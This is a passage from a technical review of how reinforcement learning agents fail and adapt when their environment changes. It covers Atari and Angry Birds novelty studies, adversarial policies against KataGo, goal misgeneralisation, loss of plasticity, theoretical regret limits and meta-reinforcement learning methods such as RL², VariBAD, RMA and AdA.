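Blüml and colleagues measured changes in performance, and most of their human players were not very good to begin with, which is one reason to be cautious about the paper's title. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the score of someone who starts at −15 can drop by at most 6 points.

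The human scores also include learning, because people had 15 minutes to get used to the changed game while the agents' policies stayed fixed. Everyone played the changed version last, so ordinary practice may have contributed to the improvement. A sample instruction page from the study even states that all the cars have stopped. The experiment is strong evidence that the agents' policies were fragile, but it cannot show how quickly the agents would have adapted if allowed to learn.

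### New physics in Angry Birds

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, allowed some of their agents to learn after the change. They built tasks in a clone of Angry Birds around five physical scenarios: hitting a target with a single force, hitting it with several forces, and making objects roll, fall or slide onto it. They combined each scenario with eight novelties, one for each type in SAIL-ON's final scheme, to produce 40 kinds of changed task. They designed every pair of normal and changed tasks so that the solution to the normal task would not work on the changed one.

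The evaluation covered 11 agents. Three followed hand-written strategies from earlier Angry Birds competitions, and one fired at random. Another searched for a combination of target, trajectory and timing that worked, then reused it until it failed. The other six used one of two neural networks, either DQN or a network designed to represent relations between objects. Each network was tested with a fixed policy, with continued normal training, and with an added adaptation method called NAPPING. NAPPING finds the kinds of situation in which the old policy fails and changes the agent's actions only there (Xue, 2024, *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*).

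The 47 human participants were not experienced players. They had only four changed tasks in each trial, while the agents had 40. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed among the last two in a trial for people and the last 20 for agents.

| Change | People | DQN, fixed | DQN, still training | DQN with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks have a new colour | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 |
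| An upward air current gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 13 | 56 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 |
| The slingshot is on the right instead of the left | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity pulls upwards | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78 | 7 | 9 | 45 |
| A storm begins after the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| Average | 84 | 15 | 19 | 44 |

Within 40 tasks, ordinary continued training raised DQN's average only from 15% to 19%, while NAPPING raised it to 44%. On magnetic objects, DQN with NAPPING ended up outperforming people, but Gamage and colleagues note that it had not reached the human level after four tasks, the number people were given.

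The two rows of near-zero scores exaggerate the agents' inability to learn. DQN chose a target, and a supplied trajectory planner turned that choice into a shot. The planner was built for normal gravity and a slingshot on the left, so learning more about targets could not correct its errors. When gravity pulled upwards, the random agent passed 3% of tasks, more than any learning agent. Without those two rows, DQN with NAPPING averages 58% and people average 80%. That gap is still large, especially since the researchers told the learning agents when the novelty had arrived but left people to notice it themselves.

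People also needed time to adapt. When the air current reversed, they passed about 40% of their first two changed tasks and 78% of the last two. They did best when the slingshot moved to the other side, which only required them to shoot in the opposite direction. They had more trouble adjusting to changes that demanded very accurate shots, so some of their failures may have come from poor aim.

### Go programs and unfamiliar opponents

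An agent's environment includes its opponents, so a new style of play can be a novelty even when the rules stay the same. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that used such a style against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo, and it learned to steer the game towards positions with a ring of connected stones, which KataGo evaluated incorrectly.

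After losing this way, a person might avoid the trap in the next game, but KataGo could not because the researchers attacked saved versions of its neural network whose weights did not change between games. The program searches ahead and responds to each move during a game, but opponents can exploit the same weakness until the developers train and release a new version.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began retraining it by starting 0.08% of the games it played against itself from positions in which the attack was already under way. KataGo gradually became immune to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the improved version, and it began to win again, though each gain in its win rate took more computing power than before.

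*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that after another year of this defence, new attackers still beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. The developers had added more ring positions as human players discovered them, and the share of training games that began from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. One attacker won 91% of its games with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. KataGo was using 512 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it looks ahead, and this attack worked less well when KataGo searched much further. A human expert could reproduce the attacks, so they did not depend on a computer's precision.

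These win rates are close to a worst case because the attackers had trained against KataGo to find its weaknesses, so they don't indicate how much performance an agent usually loses against an unfamiliar opponent. Recovery after retraining can also be narrow. KataGo regained its performance against the original attacker but remained vulnerable to a modified version of that attacker and to an entirely different attack.

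### What people bring to a new game

Human players start with years of experience of objects, movement and other games. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this experience matters by masking different kinds of visual cues that help players guess what things in a game are and how they will behave. With some of these cues missing, the time people took to solve the game rose from 2 minutes to more than 20. General expectations mattered most, such as that the screen contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike.

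The changes in HackAtari and NovPhy left most such cues in place. A person who sees a road full of stationary cars knows at once that it is safe to cross. PPO had learned only the patterns that helped it score in Freeway, where the cars were always moving during training.

Comparing how much experience people and agents had after a change can therefore mislead. People improved on most of the simplified Atari games within 15 minutes. Farebrother and colleagues' DQN agents retrained for 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, and were still well short of their original score in Freeway. But the 15 minutes don't include what the players had learned before the study, and the players and the DQN agents faced different variations.

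Someone choosing between a person and a program for a job in a changing environment has no reason to correct for the person's prior knowledge, but a researcher comparing how efficiently people and algorithms learn does. A fairer test for this purpose would teach people and agents a game with the familiar cues masked, change its rules, and let both continue to learn.

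## Why does a policy that works in training fail after a change?

When an environment changes, the old policy may fail at once, and further training may restore its performance slowly or not at all. The initial failure is partly because the original training rewards a policy only for what it does in the training environment. Recovery can then be slow or incomplete because the agent may never try a better solution, and because a neural network can become worse at learning the longer it trains.

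### Policies that tie in training

In the two-key world, a policy that only ever fetches the yellow key gets the same reward in training as one that would try the blue key if the door stayed shut. Which of the two a learning algorithm produces therefore depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, but the levels otherwise varied, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a series of moves. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the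 level.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a goal other than the one it trained on, whereas in a capability failure it dies or gets stuck. The reward function was correct throughout, but the failure arose because "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

If that diagnosis is right, a few training levels that separate the two goals should help. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels did greatly reduce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of a level could find them anywhere in it. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept heading there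 after they moved the cheese. Even when they spread the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agent relied on location until that region was quite large.

A substitute goal can also be a step towards the real one. In another set of mazes, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

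We infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To check, Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. PPO, the algorithm they used, trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to predict future reward. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. This probably makes relearning harder too, because PPO uses the critic's predictions to decide which actions to reinforce.

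Experience of the changed world may help an agent even without reward. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning on the changed levels, with no reward information there, went for the coin. On those levels, the agent could at least learn that the coin is not always at the end of the level, which it could not have learned from the original ones.

### Not knowing which environment it is

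Even an agent that has learned the right goal may not know how the test environment works. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this uncertainty changes what the best policy is. Their argument uses the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Usually the hidden part is something its sensors miss, such as an object behind a wall. In what they call an epistemic POMDP, the hidden part is the identity of the environment itself:

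1. The agent's training experience, D, is compatible with many possible MDPs. Combining D with a prior over MDPs gives a posterior probability P(M | D) for each one.
2. At the start of each episode, one MDP is drawn from this posterior. It stays the same until the episode ends.
3. The agent observes the ordinary state, such as its position, but not which MDP it is in.

A policy's expected test score is then its average score over the possible environments, weighted by their probability:

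J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

Suppose an agent stands at the locked door with both keys. Its posterior gives a 90% chance that the yellow key works and a 10% chance that the blue one does. The agent loses 1 point for each failed attempt, and the episode ends when the door opens or after 20 attempts. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Score if yellow works | Score if blue works | Expected score |
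|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the yellow key | 0 | −20 | −2.0 |
| Toss a coin before every attempt | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Use yellow with probability ¾ at every attempt | −0.33 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Try yellow, then switch to blue if it fails | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |

The fixed policy has the worst expected score, even though it is the best possible policy if the yellow key works, which is 90% likely. Switching after a failure is best overall, but it requires the agent to remember the failure. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that in a problem of this form the ideal probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the posterior probabilities. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives the ¾ in the table.

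If the yellow key always works in training, the agent gets no extra reward for learning to switch keys after a failure. It gets less reward when it chooses keys at random, so training discourages that habit.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the same idea with pictures of clothing. An agent had up to 20 guesses to name the type of item in a picture and lost a point for each wrong guess. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. Two other versions did as well as DQN in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked down its list of likely answers.

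Gathering information may even lower an agent's score in training. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads every training map perfectly, so using the map scores higher in training than peeking. In new zoos, however, peeking works better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps.

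When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best action may not be the best one in any of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and two switches. In each world, one switch adds 1 point and the other subtracts 2, but the switches trade effects between worlds. An agent without memory that can't tell the worlds apart loses half a point on average whenever it presses either switch, so it should press neither. An agent trained in only one world would never learn this, because one switch always adds a point there.

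To approximate the epistemic POMDP, Ghosh and colleagues trained four PPO policies on overlapping samples of game levels and penalized them for disagreeing with a combined policy. With 200 training levels, the combined policy outperformed ordinary PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training, ending below that of the random policy it started from. The combined policy avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues describe their method as a crude approximation, and unlike the switching policy, it still doesn't gather information deliberately. Meta-reinforcement learning addresses this by training agents on many tasks in which they do better if they learn from early attempts.

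The theory covers unfamiliar conditions better than it covers novelty. In the experiments, the test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, and the theory assumes a reasonable prior. If an agent's prior gives no probability to the blue key ever working, reasoning from that prior will never lead it to try the blue key. To prepare an agent for an unforeseen change, someone has to give it a general expectation that its knowledge may stop being true.

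### No reason to explore

After the yellow key stops working, repeated failure pushes an agent towards other actions, because PPO makes an action less likely when the result is worse than the critic predicted. When a novelty opens a shortcut, the old route still earns the predicted reward, so PPO doesn't move the policy away from it. Balloch compares this to a commuter who never considers other routes and so doesn't benefit when a slow junction on one of them speeds up.

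The agent might still find the shortcut by accident, but this becomes rarer as training continues because policies usually grow less random as they improve. If a trained policy chooses a particular unfavoured action 1% of the time, and the shortcut begins with three such actions in a row, the agent will enter the shortcut on about one attempt in a million. With NovGrid's lava, this is even less likely, because stepping on lava before the change lost the agent a point and ended the episode, so it learned to avoid the squares it now needs to cross.

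Balloch's results with Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and practises inside it, suggest that this is a separate problem from slow learning. Dreamer adapted to the key swap faster than PPO, but unlike PPO, it never found the way across the safe lava. These results are averages over only three runs. Dreamer could evidently relearn when the old policy failed, but in the lava world its model presumably kept predicting that lava was fatal, so its imagined practice kept favouring the old route.

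Low randomness may also interfere with learning. When actions are continuous, such as the force at a robot's joint, PPO typically draws each action a from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gradient that adjusts the mean is proportional to (a − μ)/σ². A typical action lies about σ away from the mean, so halving σ doubles the gradient's typical size. Large gradients can make training unstable. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a theoretical and experimental link between σ and a network's later ability to learn.

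### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights. Each update on new data improves the network's output for those data but may worsen its output for others, which is how catastrophic forgetting happens. Ordinary training doesn't protect the skills that the agent still needs after a novelty. In the two-key world, an agent stuck at the door gets new experience only from its own side. The route from the door to the goal hasn't changed, yet the updates can damage what the network had learned about it. Forgetting may also explain why Farebrother and colleagues' Breakout agent got worse during its first 10 million frames of retraining.

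Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which the network becomes less able to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) showed how severe it can be, using a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". The ant earns reward mainly for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the coefficient of friction between its feet and the floor to a value between 0.02 and 2, so the ant had to relearn how to walk each time.

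Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change in friction and then kept getting worse. Changing the settings of Adam, the method PPO used to update its weights, slowed the decline but did not stop it. PPO collapsed even when the friction never changed. Its score rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, so they would not see the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both problems, since the agent forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn one.

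Inside the networks, they found three changes that accompanied the decline:

- Many units became dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If it outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, and ordinary training cannot revive it.
- The weights grew steadily, which can slow learning.
- The units became more alike, leaving the network with fewer distinct features to build on.

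Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly replaces a few of the least useful units. It adds these steps to normal training:

1. Keep a running measure of each unit's usefulness. After every update, the new value is 0.99 times the old value plus 0.01 times the size of the unit's output multiplied by the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights.
2. From time to time, pick the least useful unit in each layer.
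3. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that replacing it doesn't disturb what the network currently does.
4. Protect it from replacement for a while, because a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise look useless straight away.

In the ant experiments, each layer had 256 units, and continual backpropagation replaced about one unit per layer every 39 updates. Combined with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, it largely prevented the decline. L2 regularisation alone also helped, but the penalty had to be so strong that the ant never found the better ways of walking. Continual backpropagation without the penalty was very sensitive to its settings, so the evidence in reinforcement learning supports using the two together.

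The three internal changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. In an image classification test, dropout increased the loss without worsening any of the three measures. *AltNet* (2025) says that the precise cause remains unknown and that no proposed explanation holds across all settings.

It is also unclear how much plasticity loss contributes to failure after a single novelty. Dohare and colleagues say that it builds up over many tasks and may not occur over a few, where earlier learning usually helps. But the collapse under constant friction shows that long training can do damage before the environment changes. Such damage could explain why Farebrother and colleagues' retrained Hero agent did worse than one trained from scratch, and why it did much better with dropout and a penalty on large weights. The benefit of the penalty fits Dohare and colleagues' findings, but the use of dropout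 doesn't, and neither team's experiments settle the question.

Later studies found that loss of plasticity depends heavily on the learning method. In the test environment *Forager* (2026), DQN showed no severe loss of plasticity when tasks changed. PPO did, but a penalty for moving away from the initial weights prevented it completely. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) added continual backpropagation to the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 on simulated robot tasks. This generally did no better than plain TD3, which suggests that forgetting was the greater difficulty there.

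One likely reason for the difference is that DQN and TD3 train on a large store of past experience, called a replay buffer, while PPO uses mostly recent data. Dohare and colleagues say that large buffers can hide the effect of new data. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) report in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* that loss of plasticity disappears when a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) processes a replay buffer. They tested regression, classification and the prediction of future reward, but not agents that choose actions.

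Replay has its own disadvantages after a novelty. If the buffer is full of episodes in which the yellow key opened the door, the agent will keep learning to fetch that key. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related problem called primacy bias. The buffer fills gradually, so the agent trains on its earliest experience more often than on what comes later and can overfit to that early experience.

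Liu and Mou (2026) make a more general criticism in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, arguing that research on plasticity relies on abrupt task changes, which are rare in reality. In four supervised learning tests with images and text, networks kept their plasticity longer when one task blended gradually into the next. Dohare and colleagues did find a loss of plasticity in one slowly changing problem, but their network had only five hidden units. Liu and Mou may be right that common tests exaggerate the problem for many applications, but their results are less reassuring here because novelties are abrupt by definition. They also suggest mixing old data with new to soften an abrupt change, but an agent could do this only if it had kept the old data and knew when the change had happened.

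### Limits on any method

Theorists have studied how well an agent can do when its environment keeps changing. They usually measure dynamic regret, which is the total reward the agent misses compared with always following the best policy for the environment as it currently is. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, cite an algorithm that guarantees, up to constants and logarithmic factors, a total regret of at most

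H × (S × A × Δ)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the total running time. The variation budget, Δ, is the total amount by which the environment changes over that time.

Dividing the regret bound by T gives a bound on average regret proportional to (Δ/T)^(1/3). After a single novelty, Δ stops growing, so this bound shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience, but halving it takes eight times as many steps. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, Δ grows in proportion to T and the bound stays constant. The bound also grows with the number of states. For an agent that sees raw pixels, that number is so large that the bound has no practical value.

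Regret measures the reward an agent loses while learning about a change from experience. Papadimitriou and Peng ask how much computation the agent needs even if it knows exactly what has changed. The smallest change they consider to the transition function moves probability from one next state to another for a single state and action. The key swap consists of a few such changes. They prove that, in the worst case, keeping an estimate of the best achievable return up to date takes time almost proportional to S × A × H per change, so updating the old solution may save little time over starting again. A much faster method could not distinguish a case where the best policy at some point earns a quarter of the maximum reward from one where it never earns more than a hundredth. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture which roughly implies that no method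 can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than trying every combination.

The proof encodes a hard search problem in an MDP. The problem is to determine whether any set in one large collection is contained in a set from a second large collection. In a simplified version of the MDP, the agent's first action picks a set from the first collection and leads to one of its members. At any time, only the members of one set from the second collection earn a reward, so the agent is certain of a reward only if the set it picked is contained in the rewarded set. Small changes to the MDP then make each set in the second collection the rewarded set in turn. An algorithm that could quickly update the best return after each change would therefore also solve the search problem quickly, which the conjecture rules out.

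Adding a new action to a state is much easier, because the time needed to update an approximate solution depends on the episode's length and the required accuracy, not on the number of states. Updating a plan to use a shortcut created by a new action can therefore take little computation, even though an agent may never discover the shortcut.

Adaptation may still be feasible in ordinary environments despite these results. Papadimitriou and Peng acknowledge that a worst-case result is never conclusive in deep learning. Their bound is an average over a long series of changes chosen to be difficult, so a particular small change may still be easy to handle. The bound also concerns the best achievable return, while many agents need only a policy that is good enough.

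Most importantly, the theorem counts every state separately and assumes no useful pattern among them. The two-key world has many states, but a single rule, "the yellow key opens the door", covers all of them. A planning agent that stores this rule can change "yellow" to "blue" and replan, and editing the rule is no harder in a larger grid. A network trained on pixels may have no such rule to edit, and would then have to learn the effect of the swap from experience.

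## Can more varied training make later adaptation unnecessary?

A change that an agent has already met in training is not a novelty, so a designer can try to make novelties rare by training the agent under a very wide range of conditions. Developers of language-model agents can do the same by adding altered tasks to the training set.

A contextual MDP is the usual model for this kind of training. It is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, plus a context, c, that determines the transition and reward functions. In the two-key world, the context is which key opens the door. For a walking robot, it might be the friction of the floor and the weight of the load. The designer chooses a distribution of contexts, p(c), and trains the policy to maximise its average return over them:

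J(π) = E[J_c(π)], with c drawn from p(c)

where J_c(π) is the expected return of policy π in context c. The formula looks like the one for the epistemic POMDP, but there the distribution expresses what the agent doesn't know after training, and here the designer sets it beforehand.

A policy can score well on this average by acting in a way that works tolerably in every context. It can score better by inferring the context from recent experience and acting accordingly. Such a policy blurs the distinction between robustness and adaptation, because its weights stay fixed after training but its behaviour still changes with experience.

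### More levels of the same game

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety an agent needs. Their Procgen Benchmark has 16 simple video games with software-generated levels. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on unseen levels.

With small training sets, the agents scored far better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. The difference shrank as the sets grew, but closing it took as many as 10,000 levels in some games. In many games, larger sets eventually also raised the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, presumably because easier levels teach skills that help with harder ones.

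They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began on level one, and the agent moved on only when it finished a level. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Standard Atari training works roughly this way, which may help explain why Atari agents cope so badly with small changes.

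Procgen tests agents on new levels from the same generator as the training levels, so training on more levels helps only with the features that the generator varies. In the original levels of CoinRun, one of Procgen's 16 games, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Even an unlimited supply of these levels would not have taught the agent to look for it elsewhere.

### Randomised and generated environments

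Domain randomisation applies the same idea to physics. The designer trains a robot's policy in a simulator that varies quantities such as friction, mass and sensor noise, in the hope that the real values fall within the simulated range.

The resulting policy is often overcautious. Suppose long strides earn a robot 10 points on firm ground and 0 on ice, where it falls, while short strides earn 6 points on either surface. If the two surfaces are equally common, long strides average 5 points and short strides average 6, so a policy that can't tell the surfaces apart should always take short strides. It could average 8 points if it could identify the surface and take long strides only on firm ground.

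*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) measured this loss in performance for a four-legged robot in simulation. A policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 62.4% of runs, compared with 76.2% for a policy that received the true physical values.

Random variation also wastes training time, since many random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team addressed this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) by choosing tasks to suit the agent. Their simulated 3D world, XLand 2.0, can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Each task has a goal and rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. The agent may have to discover these rules by experiment.

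The team tried two ways of choosing tasks. No-op filtering compares the agent's score on a new task with that of a policy that does nothing, and keeps the task only if the comparison suggests the agent can learn from it. Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. It occasionally samples a new task, which replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if the new one has higher estimated regret.

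Both methods produced much better agents than uniform random sampling did, and prioritised level replay did best, especially when the agent had several attempts at a task. The training tasks also became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method aimed for this directly. But both methods can choose only tasks that the generator can produce.

### Policies that infer the context

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. Training repeats four steps:

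1. Draw an MDP from the training distribution.
2. Let the agent play several episodes in it. At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended.
3. Keep the network's internal state between episodes, and clear it only when a new MDP begins.
4. Adjust the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes in that MDP.

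Because the total covers several episodes, an early failure can be worthwhile if the agent learns from it what to do later. In the two-key world, an agent that had to switch keys in the first episode could go straight to the blue one in the next. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights combined with fast adaptation in the internal state.

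Duan and colleagues tested RL² on problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. With five machines and 10 choices, it averaged 6.7 wins, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 choices, it averaged 439 wins, against 464 for the Gittins index. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it. In small mazes that were new to RL², successful runs took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second.

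RL² never states what the agent believes about its environment. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, made the belief explicit. An ideal agent would use Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible MDP, and would explore only as far as the information was likely to increase its return. This calculation is impractical for all but the smallest problems, so VariBAD learns an approximation:

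1. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs a probability distribution over m, a short list of numbers that summarises the MDP. This distribution is the agent's belief.
2. A decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole run, including the part still to come.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to increase the following quantity at each step:

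   E[log p(whole run | m)] − KL(new belief ‖ previous belief)

The first term is larger when m supports accurate predictions. The second, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, discourages changes of belief that don't improve the predictions. The policy receives the current state and the belief, and learns through reinforcement learning which actions to choose.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent no longer needs the decoder. On a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD searched systematically, and by its third episode it did as well as an agent given the goal's location. A simpler Bayesian method, which picks one possible MDP at a time and acts as if it were the true one, needed six episodes.

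VariBAD also adapted within a single episode on four simulated robot tasks. In two of them, however, the robot only had to run forwards or backwards, so it had practised every possible test task during training.

A real robot may fall over before it completes one episode, so Kumar and colleagues designed Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) to adapt from half a second of experience. They trained it in simulation in two phases. In the first, an encoder compressed 17 numbers describing the robot's situation, including friction, load and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers that the policy received as input. A real robot can't measure the original 17 directly, so in the second phase another network learned to estimate the eight from the robot's recent movements and commands. For instance, if a leg moves less than the policy commanded, the robot may be carrying a heavy load. This network trained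 on movements the policy made using the network's own imperfect estimates, so the training data included stumbles.

RMA adapts in less than a second, whereas an earlier method needed four to eight minutes of data from each new situation. It succeeded in 73.5% of simulated runs, close to the 76.2% for the policy that knew the true values. A version that estimated the physical quantities directly succeeded in 56.5%. The eight numbers only have to lead to the right action, even if they describe the floor incorrectly. Without any estimates, RMA's policy succeeded in 52.1% of runs, fewer than the policy trained with domain randomisation, probably because it had learned to depend on the estimates.

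DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) applied meta-reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. It uses a Transformer as its memory and trained for 100 billion steps, or at least a century of play, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Its score improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator.

The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to people. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA's scores rose about as steeply as people's. In one task, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA had also already practiced an enormous amount in XLand, so we can infer little from the comparison about how efficiently it learned in the first place.

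*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) added an explicit way to correct a mistaken belief. Its method, SCOUT, represents a robot arm's belief about an object as a list of numbers and uses it to predict the outcome of each action. After every attempt, the software adjusts the belief so that the predictions better match all the outcomes so far, while the network's weights stay fixed. The policy then uses the revised belief to choose the next action. For example, if the robot lifts an unevenly weighted bar, the direction of the tilt shows which way to move the grip.

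Li and colleagues tested SCOUT on simulated doors that look alike but open in different ways. It fully opened 97% of them within 20 steps, compared with 68% for a similar policy that read the history of attempts but did not correct its belief in this way. After training only in simulation, it also picked up a real uneven bar in an average of 1.8 to 2.7 attempts, depending on the bar's centre of mass. Without adaptation, the robot needed 3.0 to 3.6 attempts.

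### What a prior rules out

Duan and colleagues describe the training distribution as the prior that they want to build into the agent. The two-key world shows what follows from this. Suppose that a working key jams on one attempt in ten, and the wrong key never opens the door. Before the agent arrives, it assigns probability p to the possibility that the keys have been swapped. After n failed attempts with the yellow key, Bayes' rule gives

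P(swapped | n failures) = p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.1ⁿ)

The table shows the result for three priors.

| Failed attempts | p = 0 | p = one in a million | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 4 | 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If trying either key takes the same effort, the agent should switch once the probability of a swap passes 50%. With a prior of 1%, the probability just passes that point after two failures. With a prior of one in a million, it does so after six, only four more, because each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by ten. With a prior of zero, the agent attributes every failure to chance and never switches. A designer therefore gains much more by giving an unlikely change some small probability than by estimating that probability accurately.

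The evidence accumulates more slowly when failures are common anyway. If a working key jammed half the time, each failure would only double the odds that it no longer worked, and an agent that initially gave this a 1% probability would need seven failures before it switched.

An agent must also allow for rules that change partway through a task. RL², VariBAD and AdA all trained agents on tasks whose rules stayed the same until the agent's memory was cleared. If the rules can't change, a single success with the yellow key proves that the blue key is wrong, and no number of later failures can reverse that conclusion. An agent trained this way may therefore fail when one version of a task changes into another, even if it saw both versions in training. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the physical values during training runs, on average once every 250 steps.

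Neural networks follow Bayes' rule only approximately. An agent that never saw the blue key work may still try it by accident, and one that saw it work in 1% of training episodes may not have learned to use it. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on tasks outside VariBAD's training distribution, the encoder's beliefs will be wrong and the policy will not have learned how to act on kinds of belief it has not encountered. They suggest that the agent might then need further training.

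### Tests outside the training range

Most of the results above come from tasks similar to those in training. The exceptions are more informative about novelty.

| Method | Training conditions | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 5×5 mazes | 9×9 mazes, with four times as many steps allowed | Reached the target in 97% of first episodes |
| RL² | Two episodes per maze | Five episodes per maze | Success rate stayed above 99% in small mazes |
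| RMA | Loads of up to 6 kg | A real load of 12 kg, as heavy as the robot | Could still walk, with a high success rate |
| RMA | Uneven but solid ground | Sand, mud and tall grass | No failures |
| RMA | No stairs | Stairs on a hiking trail | Walked down them in 70% of trials |
| AdA | One to six attempts per task | Up to 13 attempts | Scores kept improving |
| AdA | Almost no tasks that require tools | Using one object to move another | Failed where people succeeded |
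| SCOUT | Three separate parts of a range of friction or weight distribution | The two parts in between | Needed 1.1 to 2.0 times as many attempts |

Adaptation in the larger mazes was weaker than the success rate suggests. The second episode was at least as short as the first in 71% of the larger mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones. Duan and colleagues also took these figures from their best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

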